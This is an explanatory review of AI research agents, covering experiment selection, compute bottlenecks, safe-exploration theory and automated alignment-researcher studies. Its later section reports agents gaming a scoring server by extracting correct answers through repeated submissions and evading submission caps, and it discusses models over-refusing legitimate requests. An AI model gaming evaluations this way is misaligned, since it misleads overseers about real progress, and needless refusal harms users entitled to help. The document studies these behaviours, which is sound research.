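In a control condition, the computer placed the particles at random instead of letting the model choose. The model still saw the results and had to work out the law, so any difference in performance came from the choice of experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both since replaced by newer models, did better when they chose for themselves. The open models did about the same either way. Opus also kept improving as it got more rounds, while GPT-5.5's pass rate showed no significant gain after the fourth round.

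Letting an agent choose its experiments can also entrench a mistake. In the world with the reversing force, one run of Opus measured the particles over long periods, saw their velocities oscillate and found the law. Another run of the same model guessed early that the force was constant over time. It then chose shorter and shorter experiments, which were too brief to show the reversal, and submitted the wrong law with confidence.

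Wiemann and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. The most common problem for Opus was a lack of experiments that could separate rival explanations (eight of 30 failures). For GPT-5.5, it was never considering the right kind of law (nine of 20), and more freedom to experiment would not obviously help with that.

The random condition still supplied experimental data, because the computer moved the particles. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) included methods that worked from a fixed set of data. One of its tests consists of 45 simulated gene networks. The task is to find every link and whether it switches a gene on or off. The paper's own system has language models propose several explanations, then runs the experiment for which those explanations predict the most different results.

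| Method | Source of data | Networks recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab | Experiments on which its explanations disagree | 31.1% |
| GIES | Fixed data | 6.7% |
| Uncertainty sampling | Experiments with the most uncertain results | 4.4% |
| Random sampling | Random experiments | 2.2% |
| Language model alone | Its own choice of experiments | 0% |

The methods differ in more than their data, so the table doesn't isolate the value of choosing experiments. The last row is the most useful for judging the effect of that freedom, because it shows that a language model that chose its own experiments without the rest of the system recovered no network exactly. GIES, a statistical method that doesn't choose its data, recovered more than the simpler methods that do. In a separate ablation, LLM-AutoSciLab's performance dropped substantially without its rule for choosing experiments.

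An agent's goal in choosing experiments also matters. On NewtonBench, a set of physics tasks with altered laws, an equation-fitting program found the right form of law 24.1% of the time from fixed data and 24.5% of the time when Bayesian optimization chose the data. Bayesian optimization, which is similar to the method that guided the robot chemist, looks for experiments with good results, and those experiments don't necessarily distinguish between two explanations.

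In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) also chose experiments for which candidate models predicted different results, and found that they worked better than random ones for discovering the laws of chemical reaction rates. Murphy ran experiments because passive data typically fits several models of a system with hidden parts, as the three genes illustrate.

Good data is still not enough if the agent can't interpret it. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a world in which 36 visible objects are appearances of a smaller number of hidden individuals. Agents first learn a false theory, that each object is separate, and then have 200 actions to find a better one. A scripted route collects all the necessary evidence in 39 actions, but a model given the full record of that route in a single prompt could not correctly predict the outcome of a new intervention. Across 11 models,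 agents left to work out their own theory abandoned the false one in an average of 46.1% of attempts, but never proposed that hidden individuals existed.

### Can thinking replace experiments in AI research?

Economists ask a similar question about whole research programmes. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, can it make up for the limit with more or better thinking? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for AI research. In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, $A$, improves at the rate

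$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}.$$

$K$ is the computing power available for research, and $L$ is the amount of thinking, whether by people or by AI. The number $\theta$ measures overall productivity, $\phi$ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. $F$ combines computing and thinking into a total research effort:

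$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}} + (1 - \gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma - 1}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on computing, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily thinking can replace computing. Suppose the two have equal weight and both start at 1, and the company multiplies its thinking by 100 without buying more computers. If $\sigma$ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and it stays below double however much more thinking the company adds.

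Whether self-improving AI could speed up without limit on a fixed stock of computers also depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, this requires $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which Whitfill and Wu regard as possible. If $\sigma$ is below 1, it requires $\phi > 1$, meaning that each advance makes the next proportional advance easier, which they consider fairly implausible.

The estimate of $\sigma$ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024. According to the model, if computing gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that spends efficiently raises its computing per researcher by $\sigma$%. Computing did get much cheaper, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, based on 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, which suggests that thinking can readily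 replace computing.

However, a given amount of computing allows fewer useful experiments as models grow, because a test that is informative about a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore also ran a version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

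The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computing and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. A unit of computing became cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. The first version suggests that they were replacing people with machines as computing got cheaper, while the second suggests that they were paying more for something people could not replace.

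Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. They also had to estimate many of the salaries, and their staff numbers include people who don't do research. The question was still open a year later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing for experiments as a possible bottleneck, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out of its model for future work.

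Smaller studies show that researchers can do without some experiments. Kabra and colleagues estimate that, on the gene networks, rival methods that also chose their experiments needed about four times as many to match the Kabra system. An AI company can also save computing by testing an idea on small models and predicting what will happen in large ones. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many on the same computers. AI that extrapolated better than people do would learn even more from the same computers.

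But such savings are possible only when some experiments have already been run. Taken literally, the formula with $\sigma$ above 1 implies that enough thinking can replace experiments entirely, but the example of the three genes shows that this can't be true of every discovery. The four companies had more computing almost every year, so their spending can't show how a complete ban on experiments would have affected their research.

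## Does cautious exploration delay discovery or cap it?

Agents sometimes need to experiment to make discoveries, but some experiments do damage. Research on safe exploration looks for ways an agent can learn by trial and error without causing harm. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish it from safe reinforcement learning in general, which requires only the final policy to be safe. Safe exploration also requires every policy the agent tries while learning to be safe. For example, a self-driving car that hits pedestrians while learning to avoid them doesn't meet this requirement, even if it drives safely afterwards.

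Such caution might delay discoveries, which a patient developer can tolerate. It might also cap them, so that the agent never makes some of them, however long it searches.

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the agent is in a situation $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which brings a reward $r$ and a cost $c$ that measures harm. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, look for the policy $\pi$ that solves

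$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later steps less weight, and $d$ is the maximum acceptable harm. For a robot car on a test track, the reward could measure progress towards a goal and the cost could count collisions. Safe exploration also requires the inequality to hold in every episode of learning. The agent has no action mask to rule out harmful actions in advance, so it has to learn which actions to avoid without violating the inequality.

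If the most rewarding policy is harmful, the limit on harm lowers the highest reward the agent can achieve, even with perfect learning. The shadow price measures how much reward a slightly looser limit would add. Caution during learning can reduce reward further, because the agent may never find the best policy that the limit allows.

### Paying for experiments with safe rounds

In some problems, caution causes only a delay. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and learns their average rewards by trying them. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that earns a steady income from its website and wants to try new designs. At no time can it afford to be more than 10% behind what the present design would have earned. Let $\mu_0$ be the average reward from the present design,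 $\mu_{a_s}$ the average reward from the design used in round $s$, and $\alpha$ the permitted loss. The company then requires

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every round } t.$$

Suppose the present design earns 0.5 per round and the company may lose at most 10% of that, so it must average at least 0.45. Each round with the present design adds 0.05 to a surplus that the company can use for tests. Testing a design that earns nothing for one round uses 0.45 of the surplus, so the company needs nine rounds with the present design for each such test. Testing a design that earns 0.4 uses only 0.05, which the company builds up in one round.

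The number of safe rounds per worthless test is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, whatever the present design earns. It rises steeply as the permitted loss shrinks.

| Permitted loss | Safe rounds needed per worthless test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

If the company accepts no loss at all, caution caps discovery rather than just delaying it. Safe rounds then build up no margin for later losses, so the company can never try a design that might be worse than the present one.

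Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts each round by picking the option with the highest plausible reward, as many bandit algorithms do. It then checks, using pessimistic estimates of its earnings so far, whether trying that option could overdraw the savings. If so, it plays the present design instead. With $K$ alternatives, its regret after $T$ rounds is, with high probability, at most of the order of

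$$\sqrt{K T \ell} + \frac{K \ell}{\alpha \mu_0},$$

where $\ell$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $T$. The square root is the regret that an ordinary algorithm would have anyway, and the fraction is the price of caution. Because the fraction hardly grows, it makes up less and less of the total. Ignoring constant factors and treating $K\ell$ as fixed at 100, the price of caution in the example is 2,000. The ordinary regret is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 100,000 after 100 million.

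A simpler method plays it safe until it has accumulated enough reward to cover any loss that learning might cause, and only then explores. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example. A cautious company does better to spread its experiments among its safe rounds than to postpone them all until it has enough reward to cover the possible losses.

Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can entirely avoid the loss caused by caution. In the worst case, any method that respects the limit has a regret of at least the order of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, even if the company checks the limit only once, at the end. In their simulations, one option was worth slightly more than the default and three were worth slightly less. With a permitted loss of 10%, the cautious algorithm eventually did nearly as well as the same algorithm with no safety rule.

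A discovery can take longer than the regret indicates, though. At first the company can test a worthless design in only one round out of ten, so if it has to go through many of them before it finds a good one, the search takes about ten times as long as it would without the restriction. Once it has a design that earns 0.6, it can test more often, because each round with that design adds 0.15 to the savings and three rounds save enough for another test of a worthless design.

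The scheme works because a bad test loses at most one round's income and the safe option reliably makes up the loss. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the safe option can fail to do this when actions change the agent's situation. A factory that damages a machine in an experiment may earn less than usual even after it resumes its usual process, so returning to the safe policy may not build up savings at once.

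### When the best action is at the limit

An agent can earn back lost income, but some limits must hold for every action. Suppose an agent controls the heat in a chemical reactor. Yield and pressure both rise in proportion to the heat, at an unknown rate, and the pressure must never exceed a known limit. The agent can start with settings low enough to be safe at any plausible rate. It then estimates the rate from the results and moves up to the highest setting that is safe at every rate still consistent with the data.

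Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, analysed problems of this kind with any number of controls. An action $a$ is a list of settings, and an unknown list of numbers $\theta$ determines both the reward and the danger. An action is safe if $\theta^{\top} B a \le c$, where the agent knows $B$ and $c$. How fast their algorithm learns depends on the safety gap,

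$$\Delta = c - \theta^{\top} B a^*,$$

which is the room left between the limit and the best safe action $a^*$. In the reactor, the gap is positive if the pressure stays below the limit even with the heater at its maximum. It is zero if the pressure limit is what prevents more heat.

If the gap is positive and the agent knows its size, a short period of cautious experiments is enough to show that the best action is safe. The length of this period grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$ and with $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it. The agent then learns as if there were no safety rule, and its total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. If the gap is zero, the agent can approach the best action only from the safe side, and Amani and colleagues could guarantee only that regret grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates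 give 1,000 and 10,000 over a million rounds.

In both cases, the average regret per round falls towards zero, so caution delays discovery without capping it. The guarantee is weakest for binding limits, though the algorithm may be the reason. Amani and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ could be improved, and *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a modified version of another algorithm that achieves roughly $\sqrt{T}$ in their setting. If that result covers a gap of zero, a binding limit need not slow learning as much.

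The straight-line relationship makes this problem manageable because the agent can use the rise in pressure at low heat to calculate the rise at settings it has never tried.

### Two islands

When the relationship can curve, safe experiments reveal less about distant options, and caution can cap discovery. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for this case. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a version of it to tune their quadrotor. Sui and colleagues applied it to problems including the choice of electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can cause pain.

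An agent's options are like a landscape that is partly under water. Each place is an option, its height is how well the option performs, and everything below the waterline is unsafe. An explorer starts on dry ground and must stay on it. She can measure the height only where she stands, but she knows that it never changes by more than half a metre per horizontal metre. If she is 3 metres above the water, everything within 6 metres of her must be dry. She can walk to any of those places, measure again and extend the area she knows to be dry.

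Near the shore she is only just above the water, so she can be sure of only a short distance ahead. She eventually maps her island and can climb its highest hill, which is 40 metres high. Another island across a strait has a 100-metre mountain. She will never climb it, because every route goes through water, and in the fog she can't discover that it exists.

In SafeOpt, $f(a)$ is the height of option $a$, $h$ is the waterline, $L$ is the steepest possible slope, $d(a',a)$ is the distance between two options, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains after repeated measurements. If the explorer already knows that the places in a set $S$ are dry, one more round of measurements can extend that set to

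$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{a : f(a') - \varepsilon - L\,d(a',a) \ge h \text{ for some } a' \in S\}.$$

Repeating this until the set stops growing gives the reachable set, which contains every option the explorer can ever reach. At each step, SafeOpt considers the options that might be best and those that might expand the set known to be safe, and measures the one whose value is most uncertain. With high probability, it never tries an unsafe option, and it finds an option whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the reachable set.

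Sui and colleagues explain that no other safe algorithm could guarantee a better result under the same assumptions. If an algorithm can know heights only to within $\varepsilon$, it can't establish that anything outside the reachable set is safe. The cap therefore comes from strict safety combined with limited knowledge, and a more intelligent explorer would face it too. A decade later, the guarantee in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still covers only the best reachable option.

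The explorer may also miss places that she could have reached on dry land. Suppose a long land bridge joins the islands half a metre above the water, but her measurements can be wrong by a metre. She can't be sure that the bridge is dry, so she has to turn back. She may also get stuck if she overestimates how steep the ground can be. If she assumes it can fall twice as steeply as it does, each measurement lets her go only half as far, and if the places she can step to are far enough apart, the next one may always be out of reach.

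Yang, Zheng and Li describe the same process for agents whose actions change their situation. Data from the safe area improve the agent's model of the world, and a better model lets the agent recognize more of the world as safe. They prove that the safe area can grow only if the world has some kind of continuity, so that data from inside the area are informative about what lies outside. The process eventually reaches an equilibrium in which neither the area nor the model can improve, though the area may still be smaller than what is truly safe. To reach a separate safe region, the agent would probably have to start again inside it, which a developer could arrange if a human expert or a simulation had already found a safe option there.

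### A rope for the explorer

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for robots to reach safe settings that are separated from their initial safe settings by unsafe ones. A robot usually takes some time to fall over or hit something, so a computer can watch it and intervene, whereas SafeOpt assumes that nobody can interrupt an experiment once it has begun.

GoSafe first explores the safe area as SafeOpt does. It then learns the positions and speeds from which a backup controller can still rescue the robot. Finally, it tries settings that might be unsafe, and the backup takes over if the robot reaches the edge of those conditions. In the island picture, the explorer now wades into the strait with a rope around her waist, and a companion pulls her back if the water is about to get too deep. If she reaches the other side, she maps the new island in the usual way.

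Baumann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the robot moves, GoSafe has a high probability of finding the best safe settings anywhere. They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motorized rotating arm. GoSafe removes the cap but delays discovery, since it needs extra experiments to learn what the backup can do and has to cut some experiments short.

The method works only if danger develops slowly enough for someone to step in. A chemist can cool a reaction that overheats gradually, but has no time to cool one that explodes.

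### An agent that tries everything

Removing all caution doesn't remove the cap, because an agent that destroys itself makes no further discoveries. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about agents that explore thoroughly enough to succeed anywhere. Let $V^*(h_t)$ be the best expected future reward after the history $h_t$, and let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be what the agent's own policy will earn. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

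$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t)\right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The comparison starts from wherever the agent is at the time. If it has fallen into a pit with no way out, it behaves optimally by doing the best it can in the pit.

The theorem is that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues don't need to define destruction, because the result covers any event, which either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. Even a pen can be dangerous, so an advanced agent in the real world can escape destruction only if its possible actions become severely restricted.

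The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has pressed a certain button 100 times and never presses it again. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, the 101st press would bring maximal reward forever. The agent can't rule out this environment, where never pressing the button again would keep its reward below the best possible forever. To be optimal in every environment, it must press again, and the same argument applies after 101 presses, after 102, and so on. The proof needs No Heaven because an agent that was already getting the maximum reward would lose nothing by ignoring the button.

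The same reasoning applies to longer sequences of actions, including dangerous ones. If each attempt has at least a probability $p$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $m$ attempts is at most

$$(1-p)^m,$$

which falls to zero as the attempts continue. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of survival is about 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, so a reckless agent could make many discoveries first. Being optimal in every conceivable environment is also an extreme requirement that people don't meet. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity.

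A rational agent may also stop exploring even when nobody restricts its actions. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either never gives a reward, or starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step and keeps doing so. The agent initially considers these equally likely. Trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent should explore. But if that action gives no reward at step 100, the chance that it ever will falls to 1 in 103, and another try is worth less than 0.46. The agent should then take the safe action permanently, so it would miss the discovery if the second action started giving rewards at step 200.

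### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee usually takes whichever action it expects to be best. Sometimes it lets the mentor choose instead, more often when it expects to learn more from the result. Since Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it eventually has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor's choices, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

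Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 100 cells. Some cells dispensed rewards, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a large penalty at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three agents built to explore thoroughly, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose in only about 7% of steps.

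Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the agent can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on false expectations. Mentee is also guaranteed much less than the best possible performance. If the mentor avoids part of the world out of habit, Mentee may never find out what is there. A mentor can therefore replace the risk of destruction with a cap on discovery set by the mentor's caution.

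### Heaven or hell

An agent without a mentor may face a question that no safe experiment can answer. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which Plaut had earlier set out with other colleagues. One of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited harm, and nothing indicates which is which, so the agent can only guess. Neither more thought nor more time to learn helps, because a single wrong choice can do more harm than the agent could ever make up for.

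Liaw and Plaut study an agent that, in each round, sees a situation and either abstains, which earns zero, or acts, which earns at most 1 but can do any amount of harm. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in the most familiar situation and that the result of acting can change only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

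They prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution can't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 rounds, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar situation, and the result can worsen by up to 1 per unit of distance. From what the agent knows, acting could earn 1 every time or −999 every time. If it never acts, it misses out on 1,000 in the first case, and if it acts even once, it loses 999 in the second.

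Caution works better when situations come from a fixed distribution that doesn't move further from the familiar situation as the number of rounds grows. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only in a trusted region around that situation, and only where its evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead. Average regret per round then falls towards zero, although the guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of features describing a situation grows.

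A research agent looking for something very different from what people already know is closer to the bad case. It has little experience near its target, so it has the least evidence about safety where it most needs to experiment.

### Tests on robots

Real robots fall between these extremes, because their designers know something about what is dangerous. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, became a standard test for cautious learning. In a typical task, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The benchmark records reward and safety violations separately, so a robot can't offset collisions by reaching the goal quickly.

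Wendl and colleagues tested a method called SOOPER on one of these tasks, among others. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data, and the agent then tries better policies on the real task. At each step, a monitor adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the cautious policy took over after the next action. If the total would exceed the limit, the cautious policy takes over. The agent does its riskier experiments in a simulation built from its own data, where crashes do no damage.

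| Test of SOOPER | Reward | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks that differed from the agent's earlier training | Equal to or better than rival methods that stayed safe | Met throughout |
| Swinging up a pole, using camera images | Close to the best possible | Met |
| Steering a real model car around three tyres | About twice that of the cautious starting policy | Met throughout |

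The pole task is the clearest sign that a cautious learner can come close to the best result. The main comparisons tested SOOPER only against other methods that learn under a safety limit, so they don't show how much more reward an unrestricted learner would have received. It is also easier to double the reward of a deliberately cautious policy than that of a good one.

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER approaches the best safe policy while respecting the limit in every episode, with high probability. SOOPER avoids the cap on SafeOpt because they assume that the cautious policy, whatever situation it takes over in, causes no more harm than the best safe policy would. The agent can therefore explore wherever the best safe policy leads, since the cautious policy can take over there without doing more harm. They also assume that the best safe policy causes slightly less harm than the limit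 allows, as in the easier case of Amani and colleagues.

Yang, Zheng and Li make weaker assumptions about rescue and guarantee less. On classic control tasks, their algorithm enlarged the safe area without any violations and reached its equilibrium within a few rounds. At that point their method could not safely expand the area further, though the truly safe area may be larger.

### Cautious language models

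Developers also train language models to be cautious, mainly by teaching them to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues gave safety training to models that had already learned to reason at length. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. Unlike a ban on an experiment, this training also affected problems that the models were still free to solve. The result may not hold for all safety training, since these models learned to reason first and to be safe afterwards.

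A refusal can also delay or prevent someone else's discovery. If a model refuses to help a virologist with a legitimate experiment, she may find the answer in a textbook and lose only an afternoon. But if the answer isn't available elsewhere, she may never make the discovery.

Even an accurate filter can refuse many more scientists than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 questions about dangerous viruses come from attackers, and a model refuses 99% of those questions and 2% of the rest. It then refuses 99 questions from attackers and 1,998 from legitimate users, or about 20 legitimate questions for every one from an attacker.

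## Do fixed workflows hold back AI researchers?

Suppose a research agent has an idea that depends on an untested assumption. It could check the assumption in ten minutes, but its prescribed workflow doesn't allow quick checks. The agent has to write a full plan, write the code, and then run the whole experiment.

### Nine copies of Claude

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how they gave an open problem in AI safety to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with almost no prescribed steps. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, many of them wrong, and try to make the strong model better than its teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered,

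$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $s$ is the strong model's accuracy after training, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels, a method that gets it to 70% scores 0.5.

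Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked far more hours and could submit unlimited answers for scoring.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. The correct answers stayed outside the sandboxes. Within these limits, each agent decided for itself when to form a hypothesis, analyse data or train a model.

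During development, the researchers had also tried giving the agents a fixed cycle: propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a brief test, run the full training and analyse the results. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), too much structure "hurt their progress badly". The fixed cycle pushed agents into full experiments before they had tested the assumptions behind them. Without it, they ran small tests first and ran full training only if the assumptions held.

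This comparison comes from Wen and colleagues' development logs. They give no figures for it and did not validate it at full scale, so the size of the effect is unknown. Other parts of the system may also have changed between the runs they compared.

In the same logs, detailed plans appear to do similar harm. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress than when they started from broad directions. Many ideas that sounded good failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing power they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Wen and colleagues also warn against choosing the next idea purely by the scores of earlier ones. If a promising method fails because of one bad setting, a search based only on scores may drop the whole approach, while an agent that reads the training log can fix the setting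 and try again. The goal-directed search in the maze discarded useful stepping stones for a similar reason.

### Different starting points

In the main experiment, each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying tools for examining a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine got no directions, and its agents soon settled on similar ideas. The team with directions finished with more than four times the human score, and the team without them finished with almost three times.

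The researchers measured the variety of ideas as entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of agents working on method family $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is about 3.2 bits when nine agents work on nine different families, about 0.9 bits when six work on one family and three on another, and zero when all nine work on the same family. It fell quickly in the team without starting directions, but the directions prevented this collapse in the other team.

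Guidance like this limits where each agent starts but can help the team explore more widely. However, Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, so some of the difference between them could be luck. A clue also seemed to help GPT-6 Astra in the rooms with altered physics.

A follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, tested guidance with many more runs. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that would reduce a fault in a small open model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares as a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was a single benchmark it didn't improve.

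The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. They started each of 30 runs from one of these ideas and let the agents in 30 other runs choose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. The guidance was fairly loose, since agents could abandon the human idea once they had implemented it and given it a fair trial.

Giving every member of a team a different human idea didn't help either. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They ran seven teams in each of three conditions: five different ideas, one shared idea, and no human idea. Teams with five different ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams that shared one. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams were near 0.4 bits in the second half of the run.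 Teams with no human idea finished highest, though the differences could have been due to chance.

This is better evidence than the April comparison because it repeats each condition seven times. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, though, because it used newer agents on a different problem and started them with detailed proposals instead of vague directions.

The August agents also followed a set cycle. They read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard, ranked several methods, wrote a short paper about the best one, had the code approved, trained the model and posted the result. They beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The people could not test and revise their proposals, so Yueh-Han and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. No team worked without the cycle, so we don't know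 how much it held the agents back. The effect may have been small, because each training run took only about half an hour and an agent lost little time by committing to a bad idea.

### Shortcuts and locked answers

Free agents also find ways to raise their score without solving the problem. In one of the April tasks, a model had to judge whether answers to math questions were correct. An agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, and had the model choose that answer without learning from the teacher. In a similar task about computer programs, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

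Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting their predictions, changing one answer, and submitting again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts and disqualified the entries that used them. Capping submissions suppressed the tricks only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the tricks.

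A rule against such shortcuts lowers the highest score an agent can get, but it doesn't prevent a discovery. In a week-long run in the August study, 12 agents trained a larger model, GLM-4-32B, to behave better on ten safety measures at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 points, but the rules rejected it because the trained model refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed got 21.6. The researchers didn't want a model that avoids harm by refusing to help. Of the 73 submissions the rules rejected, 69 failed the check on refusing harmless requests.

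The agents' methods also varied in how well they generalized. The best method from April scored 0.94 on the mathematical task and 0.47 on the programming task, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, performance rose by half a point, which could have been due to chance. They tested only one idea and suspect they measured the model's own preferences too crudely. They also think the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

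The August methods generalized better, improving results on an unseen benchmark for all ten faults. Requiring methods to improve several benchmarks at once probably helped. When the researchers scored a team on only one benchmark for prompt injection (in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). The stricter test of success ruled out more methods, but the agents' remaining findings were more widely useful.

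### Taking the scientific method apart

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) is the most detailed test of a prescribed workflow. Smith built an agent that had to follow the scientific method. In each round, it wrote a hypothesis, predicted a range for its score, changed its program, ran a test, and compared the result with the prediction. When it got stuck, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

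The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. One of the agent's programs, DALE, scored 0.842 on data for 132 proteins and ran 11 times as fast as the widely used program STREME, which scored 0.803. The score is the probability that a program ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy.

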